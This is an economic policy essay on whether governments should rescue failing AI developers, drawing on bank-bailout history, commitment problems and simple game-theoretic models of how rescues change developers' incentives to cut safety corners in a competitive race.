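### The Reconstruction Finance Corporation and the cost of failure

A study of moral hazard can make rescues look worse than they are if it ignores what would have happened without them. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. In 1932 Congress created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a public body that lent to troubled banks and railways. At first it gave banks only loans and demanded good collateral for them. From March 1933 it could also buy their preferred stock, a type of share that pays a set dividend and ranks ahead of ordinary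 shares but behind depositors.

This difference mattered a great deal to depositors. Suppose a bank owes them $95 million. It has $40 million of sound assets and other assets that will turn out to be worth $40 million, so it is insolvent by $15 million. If all depositors shared the losses, they would get 84 cents on the dollar.

Now suppose the RFC lends the bank $30 million, takes the sound assets as collateral, and the bank pays out the money to depositors who want to leave. The RFC has first claim on $30 million of what remains. That leaves $50 million for the other depositors, who are owed $65 million, so they get 77 cents on the dollar. Depositors who understand this have a reason to withdraw early, so the loan may encourage the run it was meant to stop. If the RFC instead buys $30 million of preferred stock, the bank has $110 million to repay the $95 million it owes depositors. They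 are all paid in full, and the RFC bears the $15 million loss.

*The Effects of Reconstruction Finance Corporation Assistance on Michigan's Banks' Survival* (Calomiris, Mason and colleagues, 2013) examines how the corporation's loans and preferred stock purchases affected Michigan banks from 1932 to 1934, a period that included a severe local banking crisis. Because banks that got help may have differed from those that did not, the study used factors that affected whether a bank got help but did not directly affect its risk of failure. The loans had no statistically significant effect on survival. The stock purchases made banks more likely to survive, and among the survivors, banks that got this help lent significantly more.

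The two programmes are hard to compare directly because they operated in different conditions. In March 1933 the federal government closed every bank and let them reopen only after checking them, and federal deposit insurance began the following January. Stock purchases had a better chance of working in that setting than loans had during the panic. The study also provides little evidence about moral hazard, since a bank can survive and lend more whether it takes more risk or less.

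In *How to Restructure Failed Banking Systems*, Calomiris and Mason see a respectable case for rescuing banks because banks have knowledge of their borrowers that is hard to replace. A local bank may have decades of experience with a shopkeeper whose accounts would mean little to another lender. If the bank closes, a reliable borrower can lose access to credit. They weigh this against the damage that rescues do to market discipline. After comparing the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) with Japan's bank rescues in the 1990s, they favour requiring owners to put in new money alongside the state and limiting dividends.

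Making a rescue less likely can also hurt borrowers, even if no bank fails. The German firms that kept their loans after 2001 paid more for them, and others lost credit altogether. Falasconi estimates that American lending rates rose by about half a percentage point after 2010, partly because lenders to banks were less sure of a bailout. Some of the lost loans were presumably bad, but neither study shows how many good projects also lost funding.

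Under its chairman Jesse Jones, the RFC expanded beyond rescues and became a source of money for much of the New Deal, according to Financial History (2022), and Congress repeatedly widened the range of bodies it could fund. A standing backstop for AI developers might grow in the same way, because politicians with a lending institution available will find other uses for it.

### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

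The sizes of these effects do not transfer to AI developers. German banks had seen most of their distressed neighbours rescued, so they could estimate their own chances of rescue reasonably well. No government has yet had to decide whether to save a bankrupt frontier developer, so investors have little evidence except politicians' statements. There are also too few developers to study with the methods economists use on thousands of banks.

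The rules that govern banks have no close equivalent in AI. Developers face no capital requirement, although a government that guaranteed a developer's debts could impose one, for instance by limiting how much computing power the company could reserve for each dollar of shareholders' money. The experience of the TARP banks suggests that such a limit might not prevent risk-taking. Those banks met their capital ratios but took more risk in ways the ratios did not measure. A developer might likewise keep its computing contracts within the limit but spend less time testing its models.

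Insured deposits change the effect of a guarantee in several ways, and the net effect is unclear. The savings banks got more than 60% of their funding from deposits, which remained insured after 2001, so the European Union's decision gave only their uninsured lenders reason to worry. An AI developer has no insured funding, so a guarantee on its debts might affect its lenders' behaviour more. But the guarantee would not protect the shareholders who supply most of its money. A failing bank can also keep gambling by offering slightly higher interest to attract insured deposits. Without a backstop, a developer that is losing money has less opportunity to do this, because it has to persuade investors who know they could lose everything.

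The evidence from bank rescues probably applies better to the companies that finance data centres than to AI developers. Like banks, these companies rely heavily on debt, and their lenders can compare the rent a building earns with the payments due. A public guarantee could make those lenders less careful, much as investors accepted lower interest from the guaranteed savings banks.

Bank researchers also had good data on the risks they were measuring. Mortgage records include the borrower's income, and German firms' accounts showed how close they were to default. No comparable figure exists for how carefully a developer tests a model or guards its weights. This would hamper officials as well as researchers. German supervisors could fine a bank because they had inspectors, audits and agreed standards for judging its loans. A government that rescued OpenAI without building similar expertise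 might struggle to tell whether the company's managers had become more careful.

A failed developer might be easier to replace than a failed bank, because competitors could buy its model weights and hire its researchers, while a local bank's knowledge of its borrowers is harder to transfer. But selling the weights could put a dangerous technology in new hands, a risk that selling a bank's loan book does not carry.

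Despite these differences, one result from TARP seems relevant. Banks changed their behaviour after the government approved them, even when they never took its money. If officials described one AI developer as too important to lose, its lenders and managers might treat that as a promise, and the company could take on larger commitments without receiving any public funds. Its competitors might respond too, because a rival paying more for credit could lose customers and future profits, as the unprotected bank does in *Banks without Parachutes*. The effect would be weaker if the rival could easily raise money by selling shares.

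All these studies measure financial risk, the chance that a bank or its borrowers will fail to repay. An AI developer could take more financial risk by reserving too many chips while still testing its models as carefully as before, or it could keep its finances in good order and release a dangerous model. The bank evidence is good reason to expect that a generous guarantee would encourage overbuilding, but it cannot show whether the developer would also do less to protect outsiders.

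## Why promises not to rescue are hard to keep

A promise never to rescue an AI developer faces what economists call a commitment problem. Governments have good reason to make the promise in advance, because lenders who believe it will be more careful. But when a company is about to fail, refusing help cannot undo its risky decisions. Officials then weigh the cost of a rescue against the damage the failure would do, and a rescue may look better.

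Suppose a developer's failure would cost the economy 40 and a rescue would cost the public 25. If lenders expect no rescue, they limit what the developer can borrow, and it has a 5% chance of failing each year, which costs the public 2 a year on average. If they expect a rescue, they lend freely and the chance of failure rises to 20%, so rescues cost 5 a year on average. Refusing rescues is therefore the cheaper policy, but once the developer fails, the government must choose between losing 25 and losing 40. Lenders know this, so they expect a rescue whatever the government has announced.

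The government could still refuse a rescue to protect its reputation. Refusing would cost an extra 15 immediately and save 3 a year if lenders believed the next warning, so it would take five years to recover the cost. Many of the officials who took the blame for the damage would have left office by then.

### Lehman Brothers and AIG

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to absorb $30 billion of losses so that JPMorgan Chase would buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. The Open Markets Institute argues that public anger at this deal, and at the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, was central to the decision not to save the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG, at an eventual cost of more than $270 billion in today's money.

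Officials later said they had no legal way to save Lehman because it lacked good collateral, whereas AIG could pledge profitable insurance businesses. Economists still dispute this. If the officials were right, Lehman's failure is weaker evidence of their resolve, but it still shows what happens when a refusal surprises lenders. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, writes that creditors had lent to the largest financial firms at very low interest rates because they thought the government would never let those firms fail, given the damage a failure would do. Duffie thinks they judged the damage correctly. Nobody had developed a safe way to wind down a bank of Lehman's size, so its bankruptcy was extremely costly and the trouble spread.

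An AI developer would probably fail more slowly than Lehman did, because it has no short-term lenders who can all withdraw their money within days. AIG may be a more useful comparison, because it had insured other firms against losses on mortgage debt and its failure would have passed those losses back to them. Even officials who were willing to let an AI developer go bankrupt could face similar pressure to rescue a company that had guaranteed other firms' leases or loans.

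### Emergency lending and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2010 Congress tried to make such rescues harder by passing the Dodd-Frank Act. Until then, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let the Federal Reserve lend to almost any single company in an emergency, as it did with AIG. Now the Federal Reserve needs the Treasury secretary's approval, cannot lend to insolvent borrowers, and must lend through a programme open to many firms. Its own rules require at least five eligible borrowers.

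These limits should prevent an emergency loan to OpenAI alone. They might not prevent a programme for companies that finance AI infrastructure, which number far more than five. The Federal Reserve can also use section 13(3) to support companies that aren't banks, as it did in 2020 when it bought corporate bonds with Treasury money behind it. The ban on lending to insolvent borrowers would matter only if officials judged a developer insolvent, and that judgment depends heavily on how much revenue they expect it to earn.

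Silicon Valley Bank's failure tested an even clearer rule, the limit on federal deposit insurance. Nearly 90% of the bank's deposits were above the limit, so their owners had no legal right to full repayment. Regulators still decided within a weekend to protect them all, using an exception that Congress had written for threats to the whole financial system. The Federal Reserve also opened a new programme that lent to banks against the face value of their bonds, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond that would eventually repay $100 but would sell for only $80.

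The Open Markets Institute argues that regulators gave in to wealthy depositors who exaggerated the danger. The four banks that failed in spring 2023 held only 2.5% of the American commercial banking market, and few others relied so heavily on uninsured deposits. But the institute also says that Silicon Valley Bank's collapse set off a run on First Republic, which failed seven weeks later even though regulators had guaranteed Silicon Valley Bank's deposits. So the danger to similar banks was real, even if the depositors overstated the threat to the rest of the economy. Regulators had two days to judge how far the run would spread, and a mistake in either direction would have been harmful.

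### How much rescue lenders still expect

Lenders charge less when they expect a rescue, so interest rates indicate how far they believe a government's promise not to provide one. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, used share prices, option prices and company accounts to estimate how likely each of the largest American banks was to become insolvent. If lenders charged a bank less than that risk justified, they presumably expected the government to cover some of their losses.

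The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) summarises the results for six banks. Before the 2008 crisis, market prices implied only a 5% chance that the government would refuse a rescue. That chance rose to about 10% after the crisis and later to as much as 20%, but the model's average estimate of the chance of a rescue is still roughly 87%. Berndt and colleagues also estimate that the banks' wholesale borrowing, which excludes ordinary deposits, became about 170% more expensive for a given risk of insolvency.

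A rough calculation shows how borrowing costs can rise sharply while lenders remain confident of a rescue. Suppose a bank owes $10 billion and has a 2% chance of becoming insolvent within a year, in which case its lenders would lose half their money without a rescue. If they expect no rescue, they need an extra $100 million a year to cover this risk. If they think a rescue is 95% likely, they need only $5 million. If that likelihood falls to 87%, they need $13 million. This is a 160% increase, but the bank still pays $87 million a year less than it would if lenders expected no rescue, compared with $95 million less at 95%.

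These estimates are indirect, and the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, finds potential weaknesses in every method researchers have used to measure the value of expected rescues. It agrees that the Dodd-Frank Act reduced expectations of a rescue without ending them.

Nobody can make a comparable estimate for OpenAI, which has no publicly traded shares, and Anthropic's shares have traded only since November. CoreWeave's bonds give some evidence about the neoclouds. In October 2026 investors wanted about 11 percentage points more interest from CoreWeave than from the government. If they had thought a rescue 87% likely, and had expected to lose 60% of their money in a default without one, the extra interest would have implied a default probability above 140% a year, which is impossible. Even if half of the extra interest was compensation for bearing risk, the implied probability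 would be about 70% a year. CoreWeave's lenders were evidently not counting on a rescue the way big banks' lenders do. OpenAI's lenders might be more hopeful, because its failure would hurt more companies.

### The campaign against an AI bailout

Campaigners want politicians to commit to refusing bailouts while refusing is still easy. In November 2026, the Revolving Door Project renewed its demand for a blanket refusal, saying that financial markets seemed to be buckling. The AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* asks Congress to state its position plainly. Some conservatives agree. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, accuses Republicans of leading a return to the "too big to fail" thinking of 2008.

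The Open Markets Institute makes the most detailed case against bailing out AI companies. It observes that firms seeking bailouts usually claim that they are too important to lose, and that they deserve help because they are basically sound or were unlucky. It rejects both claims for AI companies. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees and CoreWeave 2,200 when the institute was writing, against 242,000 at General Motors in 2008. Technology companies don't hold the money that households need to pay their bills, so a bankruptcy court can take its time with them. Their main physical assets are chips that last less than ten years, so a rescued company might soon need rescuing again. The institute adds that nearly every major airline that received public money after the attacks of September 2001 went bankrupt or sold itself to a rival within several years.

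The institute would help people who lost money in a crash, including retirees, electricity customers and insurance policyholders, rather than companies. It also prepares for what it calls a "lucky recession", in which something else damages the economy first and AI companies can present themselves as innocent victims. It argues that an outside shock would expose the industry's weakness but would not have caused it.

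The institute's claim that AI is not strategically important is much less convincing. Early in 2026 it described the industry as wildly unprofitable and generative AI as too unreliable for military use. Anthropic has since made a quarterly operating profit, and its revenue and number of large customers have each grown about twelvefold in a year. OpenAI is still losing money, but a strategically important company can be a poor investment. In July's British and American government test, the best models completed most of their simulated attacks on a company network. A technology that can do this matters to national security even if it makes mistakes elsewhere. The American government treated AI as a security matter in June, when it restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models.

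One argument for refusing a rescue is that a government may need advanced AI without needing to save the current owners of any particular company. Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says ‘no federal bailout for AI’* (2025) reported David Sacks's similar argument that rivals would replace a failed developer. His argument is persuasive if one developer fails through its own mistakes. It is less persuasive if investors abandon the whole industry, although Google and Meta could probably keep training models with money from their other businesses.

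### Whether a government could refuse

Trout doubts that a government can credibly promise to refuse help to a critical industry or to the victims of a major disaster. For AI, Trout thinks the expectation of help depends on two conditions. An accident must be able to do enough damage to force an emergency response, and people must see the industry as vital to the economy or national security. Trout considers the first met and the second increasingly likely, since administrations of both parties have treated AI as a national priority.

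Besides bailing out an insolvent developer, a government could offer cheap loans or contracts that help a developer recover, or provide emergency services that the developer would otherwise have to pay for. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found little lasting help of this kind, although the companies responsible relied on public emergency services and money at the time.

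A disaster could also turn the public against the industry and lead to strict regulation instead of a rescue. Trout notes that people who think such a backlash is likely should expect less help for the companies. The possibility of a backlash matters most after accidents. After a purely commercial failure, voters might resent the developer but still want to keep its services and limit the damage to their pensions.

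Leicht gives political reasons to expect a refusal even then. Governments rescued carmakers because the companies employed many voters in important states, whereas most of OpenAI's few employees live in California, which is rarely competitive. AI is also unpopular. Leicht also argues that a crash would weaken the strategic argument for a rescue, because voters would ask why such an important technology had missed its revenue targets. That last point looks weaker after the hacking tests of 2026, since a model's value to an intelligence agency does not depend on its sales.

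Officials can easily promise not to rescue AI developers while they see no serious danger. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). A crisis would test the government's resolve only if the Treasury came to believe that such risks were real.

### Support that officials do not call a rescue

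A government that has refused a bailout can still help through taxes, purchases, loans or permits. In the same post that ruled out a federal bailout, Sacks called for making permits and power generation easier, WMBD Radio reported. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists other support already in place, including tax credits for data centres, wider government use of AI, help with foreign sales, and a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to supply power for Microsoft's data centres.

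A rescue can be especially easy to disguise as a purchase. Suppose the government pays a developer short of cash $10 billion in advance for three years of service worth $6 billion. The developer gets a $4 billion subsidy, and taxpayers may also lose the service if the developer fails before delivering it. A government that pays a fair price each month for a model it needs gives no such subsidy.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act is a harder case. The Senate passed it on 19 November 2026 and the House on 1 December, by 249 votes to 176. Blum (2026) reports in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* that President Trump has pledged to sign it. The bill speeds up permits for power lines, solar farms and gas pipelines, narrows environmental reviews, and makes it harder for a later administration to withdraw permits. It matters greatly to AI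 companies because power shortages are the main obstacle to new data centres.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer concede that the bill does not explicitly charge taxpayers for a bailout, but they call it a covert bailout because it would help protect AI companies from market discipline. Environmentalists object that the bill would make gas-powered data centres easier to build (Chow, 2026, *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’*). Supporters reply that wind and solar farms need new power lines even more. Blum notes that the bill also aims to make data-centre developers pay for their own power.

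The bill could make it harder to refuse a rescue later, although it rescues nobody directly. If faster permits lead companies to borrow and build more, a crash will hurt more lenders and workers. Another measure may have a stronger effect. In summer 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, signalled that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important rules. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer criticise this measure, arguing that it makes it easier to package risky debt and sell it throughout the financial system. The more of that debt pension funds and insurers own, the more pressure officials will face to protect its value.

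### Making a refusal believable

Congress could ban rescues by law, but so far it has only a proposed resolution, which Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters presented on 28 October 2026. The resolution would not be binding (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). It opposes emergency lending under section 13(3), public investment and debt guarantees for insolvent AI firms, and the same support for financial firms that get into trouble through their exposure to AI. It calls for failed AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy (Casar, 2026).

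Congress could repeal even a binding ban on rescues. On 29 September 2008 the House voted down a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. Share prices plunged, and four days later the House approved an amended version. A ban would still be useful, because a rescue would then require a public vote rather than a decision by a few officials over a weekend, and lenders could not be sure that Congress would act in time. A ban on loans and guarantees would also have to cover generous contracts and tax relief, or officials could use those instead.

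Officials could instead stay vague, hoping lenders will fear that no rescue is coming. In the example at the start of this section, vagueness doesn't change the cost of a rescue (25) or the damage from a failure (40), so lenders who can estimate those figures will still expect a rescue. Leicht argues that vagueness benefits the developer because, as long as nobody mentions a bailout, OpenAI can reassure investors and win favourable policies on the assumption that the government would not let it collapse. Sarah Friar's "backstop" remark hurt the company because it prompted the White House to rule one out.

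A published plan instead reduces the damage a failure would do. If customers had time to switch and someone was ready to guard the model weights, the damage in the example might fall from 40 to 20, and the government would rather let the company fail than spend 25 on a rescue. Lenders have some reason to believe such plans. According to the American Economic Association, the decline in expected bank rescues fits the timing of reforms that created new ways to make creditors bear losses. But lenders still thought a rescue very likely, so publishing a plan may not be enough to convince them.

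Lenders could read a badly written plan's list of essential services as a list of companies the government would save, and lend more freely as a result. To avoid this, a plan would need to separate the services from the owners and creditors, and say who would pay to keep the services running. Limited public support need not make private firms careless. Trout describes how American nuclear operators and terrorism insurers took on more financial responsibility in return for a clear public backstop. But both programmes charged essentially flat rates instead of pricing each firm's risk, and there is evidence that the terrorism scheme made insurers less careful.

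A takeover plan and a ban on rescues could together prevent a rescue even if neither would alone. Suppose the plan reduces the damage from a failure from 40 to 30, and the delay and political difficulty of overturning the ban raise the cost of a rescue from 25 to 31. The government would still choose a rescue with only the plan, because 25 is less than 30, or with only the ban, because 31 is less than 40. With both, it would let the company fail, because 30 is less than 31, and lenders would have reason to expect that from the start.

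## Whether rescue eases or worsens the safety race

A developer running out of money may cut testing and security before it cuts anything its customers would notice. If so, a rescue could make AI safer by ending the shortage. But developers may also neglect safety to beat their rivals, and then public money might only help them race for longer. Economists have studied how money trouble affects safety mostly at airlines and in ordinary workplaces, where officials count accidents and injuries.

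### Accidents at firms short of money

Rose (1990) found in *Profitability and Product Quality* that less profitable airlines had more accidents and more minor safety incidents. The study covers 35 large American passenger carriers from 1957 to 1986, and the link was strongest among the smaller ones. Years when the industry as a whole was less profitable were not measurably more dangerous. A financially weak airline may spend less on maintenance or training, but bad management could also cause both the losses and the accidents, in which case extra cash would not make the airline safer.

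In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) addressed this problem by studying sudden changes in firms' cash flow. Their injury data came from an annual US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2016). Injury rates rose when firms took on more debt or lost cash, and fell when firms gained cash. A firm's value also dropped substantially as its injury rate rose. Neglecting safety was therefore a poor way to make money, and these firms probably did it because they lacked cash. This is the best evidence that a rescue could improve safety, although a rescue, unlike a windfall, may also lead a firm to expect help next time.

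Who supplies the money matters too. Loan agreements often contain covenants, which are promises to keep some financial measure within a limit. If a company must keep its debt below four times its annual profit, a company at 4.05 is in much the same shape as one at 3.95, but only the first company's lenders can demand new terms. Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, used such cut-offs to isolate the effect of lenders' power. Injuries and illnesses became more frequent after violations, especially at firms that struggled to raise money and had less active unions. They attribute this to creditors' interference and pressure to cut costs. A cloud company or bondholder in charge of a failing AI developer might press for similar savings, and the people at risk from a dangerous model have no union inside the company to represent them.

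Some evidence points the other way. In research publicised by Brigham Young University, Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident became 7% less likely. The risk was highest for airlines close to the goal, perhaps because small savings could be enough to reach it. Similarly, Caskey and Ozel found in 2017 that firms that only just met analysts' profit forecasts had more workplace injuries.

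These results are compatible with Rose's if ordinary pressure to hit a target and a serious shortage of cash both harm safety. But they weaken the assumption that safety declines steadily as a firm gets poorer. They also suggest that Anthropic could come under pressure even while it is rich, since it now has to satisfy the stock market every quarter.

### When fear of failure makes a firm careful

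Money trouble can also make a firm more careful if its main fear is an accident. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail because its profits are poor or because it owes too much after an accident. Spending on safety makes the accident less likely but uses up cash.

Suppose a safety programme would cut a developer's yearly chance of a ruinous lawsuit from 10% to 4%, but its cost would raise the chance of running out of cash from 5% to 8%. Ignoring the small chance of both, the total risk of failure falls from 15% to 12%, so a developer that wants to survive pays for the programme. If the developer is already so short of cash that the programme would raise the chance of running out from 30% to 40%, the total risk rises from 40% to 44%, and the developer skips it.

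Character.ai may be an example of the careful response. In November 2025, while families were suing it over harm to children, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It presumably lost users as a result, less than a year before it went bankrupt.

Trout expects frontier developers to respond with less care. A start-up that falls behind can lose its investors and face closure or a forced sale, whereas a catastrophe is rare and uncertain, so the fear of falling behind is likely to outweigh the fear of a catastrophe. However, Evans and Gilpatric assume that profits cluster around a single most likely outcome. If a company will instead either dominate its market or collapse, its level of care may rise and fall irregularly as its finances change.

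A developer whose debts exceed its worth has the strongest reason to rush. Suppose it owes 80, much of it for computing it has promised to buy, and will be worth 70 if it tests its new model properly. Its owners would then get nothing. If it skips the tests and releases early, it has a 30% chance of being worth 150 and a 70% chance of being worth 30. Its expected worth falls to 66, but its owners keep 70 if the release succeeds, so they expect 21. Such a gamble for resurrection may hurt outsiders as well as lenders.

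A government loan of 50 would not change the owners' choice. The developer would have 50 more in cash and owe 50 more, so its owners would still expect nothing from testing and 21 from rushing. If the government bought 50 of new shares instead, the shareholders together would expect 40 from testing and 36 from rushing, and would prefer to test. With only 30 of new capital, they would expect 20 from testing and 30 from rushing, and would still prefer to rush. A small rescue, or one made entirely of loans, could therefore keep a failing developer running without removing its owners' incentive to rush.

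### What AI developers have done under pressure

The best-known lapses in AI developers' safety work happened at companies that could still raise or earn plenty of money. Employees told the Washington Post that in May 2024 OpenAI squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners. That month it also disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Investors gave the company another $6.6 billion that October.

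Google was in no financial difficulty when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, yet it published the model's safety report about three weeks after the initial release, which it described as experimental. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was somewhat closer to distress when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, which it published the following month. It was trailing its rivals and spending heavily, though Musk's fortune made bankruptcy unlikely.

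These cases suggest that competition has done more than a shortage of money to weaken precautions. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change, and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. Testing this would take years of figures on safety spending, which developers do not routinely publish. But the guess fits Trout's account of how developers spend their money. They compete to fix faults that customers notice, such as invented facts, because a more reliable model sells better. Work on rare catastrophes does not raise sales in this way, so a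 rescued developer with money to spare might still spend it on something else.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how competition can erode safety even when every team fears a disaster. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

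A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and μ. When μ is high, differences in capability usually decide the race, and cutting corners gains a team little.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins are now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), where no team wants to change its choice. If μ/(*en*) is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

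When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead, Δ. The runner-up could overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up gains by overtaking only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can set its safety level as high as Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4.

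The table applies the model's formulas with μ set to 1. The percentages are chances of disaster under these assumptions, not forecasts.

| Number of teams | Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities public | Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | Enmity 0.5, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

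More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. So does more information about teams' capabilities, which is a problem for AI because developers publish their models' test scores. Extra teams can lower the risk, however, if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

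Among other simplifications, the model has a single finish line, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can learn from small accidents. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some improve the product. It is still useful for thinking about rescue, because a rescue can change how bad it is to lose and how many teams stay in the race.

### How a rescue changes one developer's choice

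A simpler example includes the rescue directly. Two developers compete for a market. The winner's owners earn 100 and the loser's earn nothing. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts corners, its chance rises to 60%, but it also runs a 5% risk of an accident that ruins it.

Without a rescue, care is worth 50 to the owners and cutting corners is worth 57 (95% of 60), so they cut corners. If the government rescues a developer that loses commercially and leaves its owners with 70, care is worth 85, the average of 100 and 70. Cutting corners is worth 83.6, because the owners have a 95% chance of avoiding a ruinous accident and, if they avoid it, a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 70. The rescue narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the owners no longer want to risk an accident in order to win.

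If the government also rescues developers after accidents, the owners keep 70 in that case too. This raises the value of cutting corners by 3.5 and makes it the better choice again.

| Government policy | Care is worth | Cutting corners is worth | Owners' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | 50 | 57 | Cut corners |
| Owners keep 70 after a commercial loss only | 85 | 83.6 | Care |
| Owners keep 70 after a commercial loss or an accident | 85 | 87.1 | Cut corners |
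| Rescue in either case, but owners lose everything | 50 | 57 | Cut corners |

Wiping out shareholders is the rescue term that best protects against financial recklessness, but it also stops the rescue from reducing the incentive to race. This is a problem for anyone who wants rescues to be harsh on shareholders.

The example assumes that owners care only about money, know the odds, expect their rival to stay careful, and decide how the developer behaves. It also assumes that the prospect of rescue doesn't change how much the developer borrows. The owners prefer care only if a rescue leaves them more than about 58. At 50, care is worth 75 and cutting corners 76. If the accident risk is 2% instead of 5%, cutting corners is worth 86.2 even when the owners would lose everything in an accident, so a payment of 70 is no longer enough to make them careful. Catastrophes that developers believe are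 very unlikely are therefore the hardest to prevent with rescue payments.

Even where it works, the rescue is an expensive way to buy safety. It costs the public at least 35 on average, because it must pay the losing owners 70 half the time. A penalty of 8 for cutting corners would lower the value of doing so from 57 to 49, below the 50 that care is worth, and would cost taxpayers nothing, but officials would have to detect the corner-cutting. A rescue that leaves owners with a large stake also brings back the financial gambling in the earlier guarantee example.

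The safer kind of rescue depends on the government refusing help after an accident, which it may find hard to do. Failures caused by accidents can also be hard to separate from commercial ones. A developer that lost customers after a security breach, for example, could describe its trouble as commercial.

### More competitors and less reward for surviving

A rescue that saves a developer but not its owners can also increase the danger, because it keeps in the race a company that would otherwise have left. In the race model, two teams with enmity of 1, unknown capabilities and μ of 0.5 face a 75% chance of disaster. If the government rescues a third team and wipes out its owners, the risk rises to 83%, because losing is as bad as before and there are more teams. If the rescue instead lets losing owners keep 70% of the winner's prize, enmity in effect falls from 1 to 0.3, and the risk drops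 to 44% even with the third team.

Comparing the race with and without the developer matters mainly when the developer would have closed or merged with a rival if it had not been rescued. Even without a rescue, bankruptcy can leave the developer, or a buyer of its models, in the race.

A rescue can also hurt careful firms, because they stand to gain when a reckless rival fails. Perotti and Suarez (2001), in *Last Bank Standing*, argue that governments should use this incentive by having solvent banks take over failed ones. The survivor then faces less competition for a time and earns more. In their model, a market that is already concentrated does not discourage speculative lending and may encourage it. The prospect of a temporary gain after another bank fails is a very effective deterrent, because only banks that are still solvent receive it. Regulators can let new banks enter later to restore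 competition.

The two-developer example can show how a rescue affects this reward. Suppose cutting corners carries a 15% risk of an accident, and each developer expects the other to cut corners. If the rival has an accident and closes, a careful developer takes the whole market. Otherwise, it has a 40% chance of winning. Its owners' expected payoff is 49, of which 15 comes from the chance that the rival closes. If it cuts corners too, their expected payoff is 48.9, so being careful is very slightly better.

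Now suppose the government takes over any developer ruined by an accident, leaves its owners with nothing, and keeps it competing at full strength. The careful developer can no longer gain from its rival's ruin, so its owners expect only 40. Cutting corners is worth 42.5 (85% of 50) and becomes the better choice. The rescue therefore makes both developers less careful, even though the owners get nothing from it. This effect would be smaller if the government kept the failed developer's service running only until its customers could move.

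The argument is stronger for accidents than for ordinary insolvency, because the developer that runs out of money first may not be the least careful, and its customers might move to a better-funded developer with worse security. Similarly, a country's five largest banks have typically taken more risk than other banks before a banking crisis and performed worse afterwards, but they have rarely failed, partly because regulators were more willing to rescue them. They gained market share, which rewarded size more than prudence.

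A rival's accident may ruin even a careful developer. Trout notes that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and that an AI disaster could have similar effects. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski describe the same contagion problem in banking. Suppose a developer's business is worth 100, and it can spend 4 on precautions that reduce its own risk of ruin by 5 percentage points. The precautions are worth 5, more than they cost, so it takes them. If there is also a 30% chance that someone else's accident will close the industry, the precautions are worth only 3.5, so it doesn't take them.

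Governments could restore developers' incentive to be careful by protecting those with good safety records when a rival causes a disaster. This protection could be financial, or it could be a promise that these developers would be allowed to keep operating. The promise would not cover the developer that caused the disaster, so it would not reward it.

### Rescuing only the better performers

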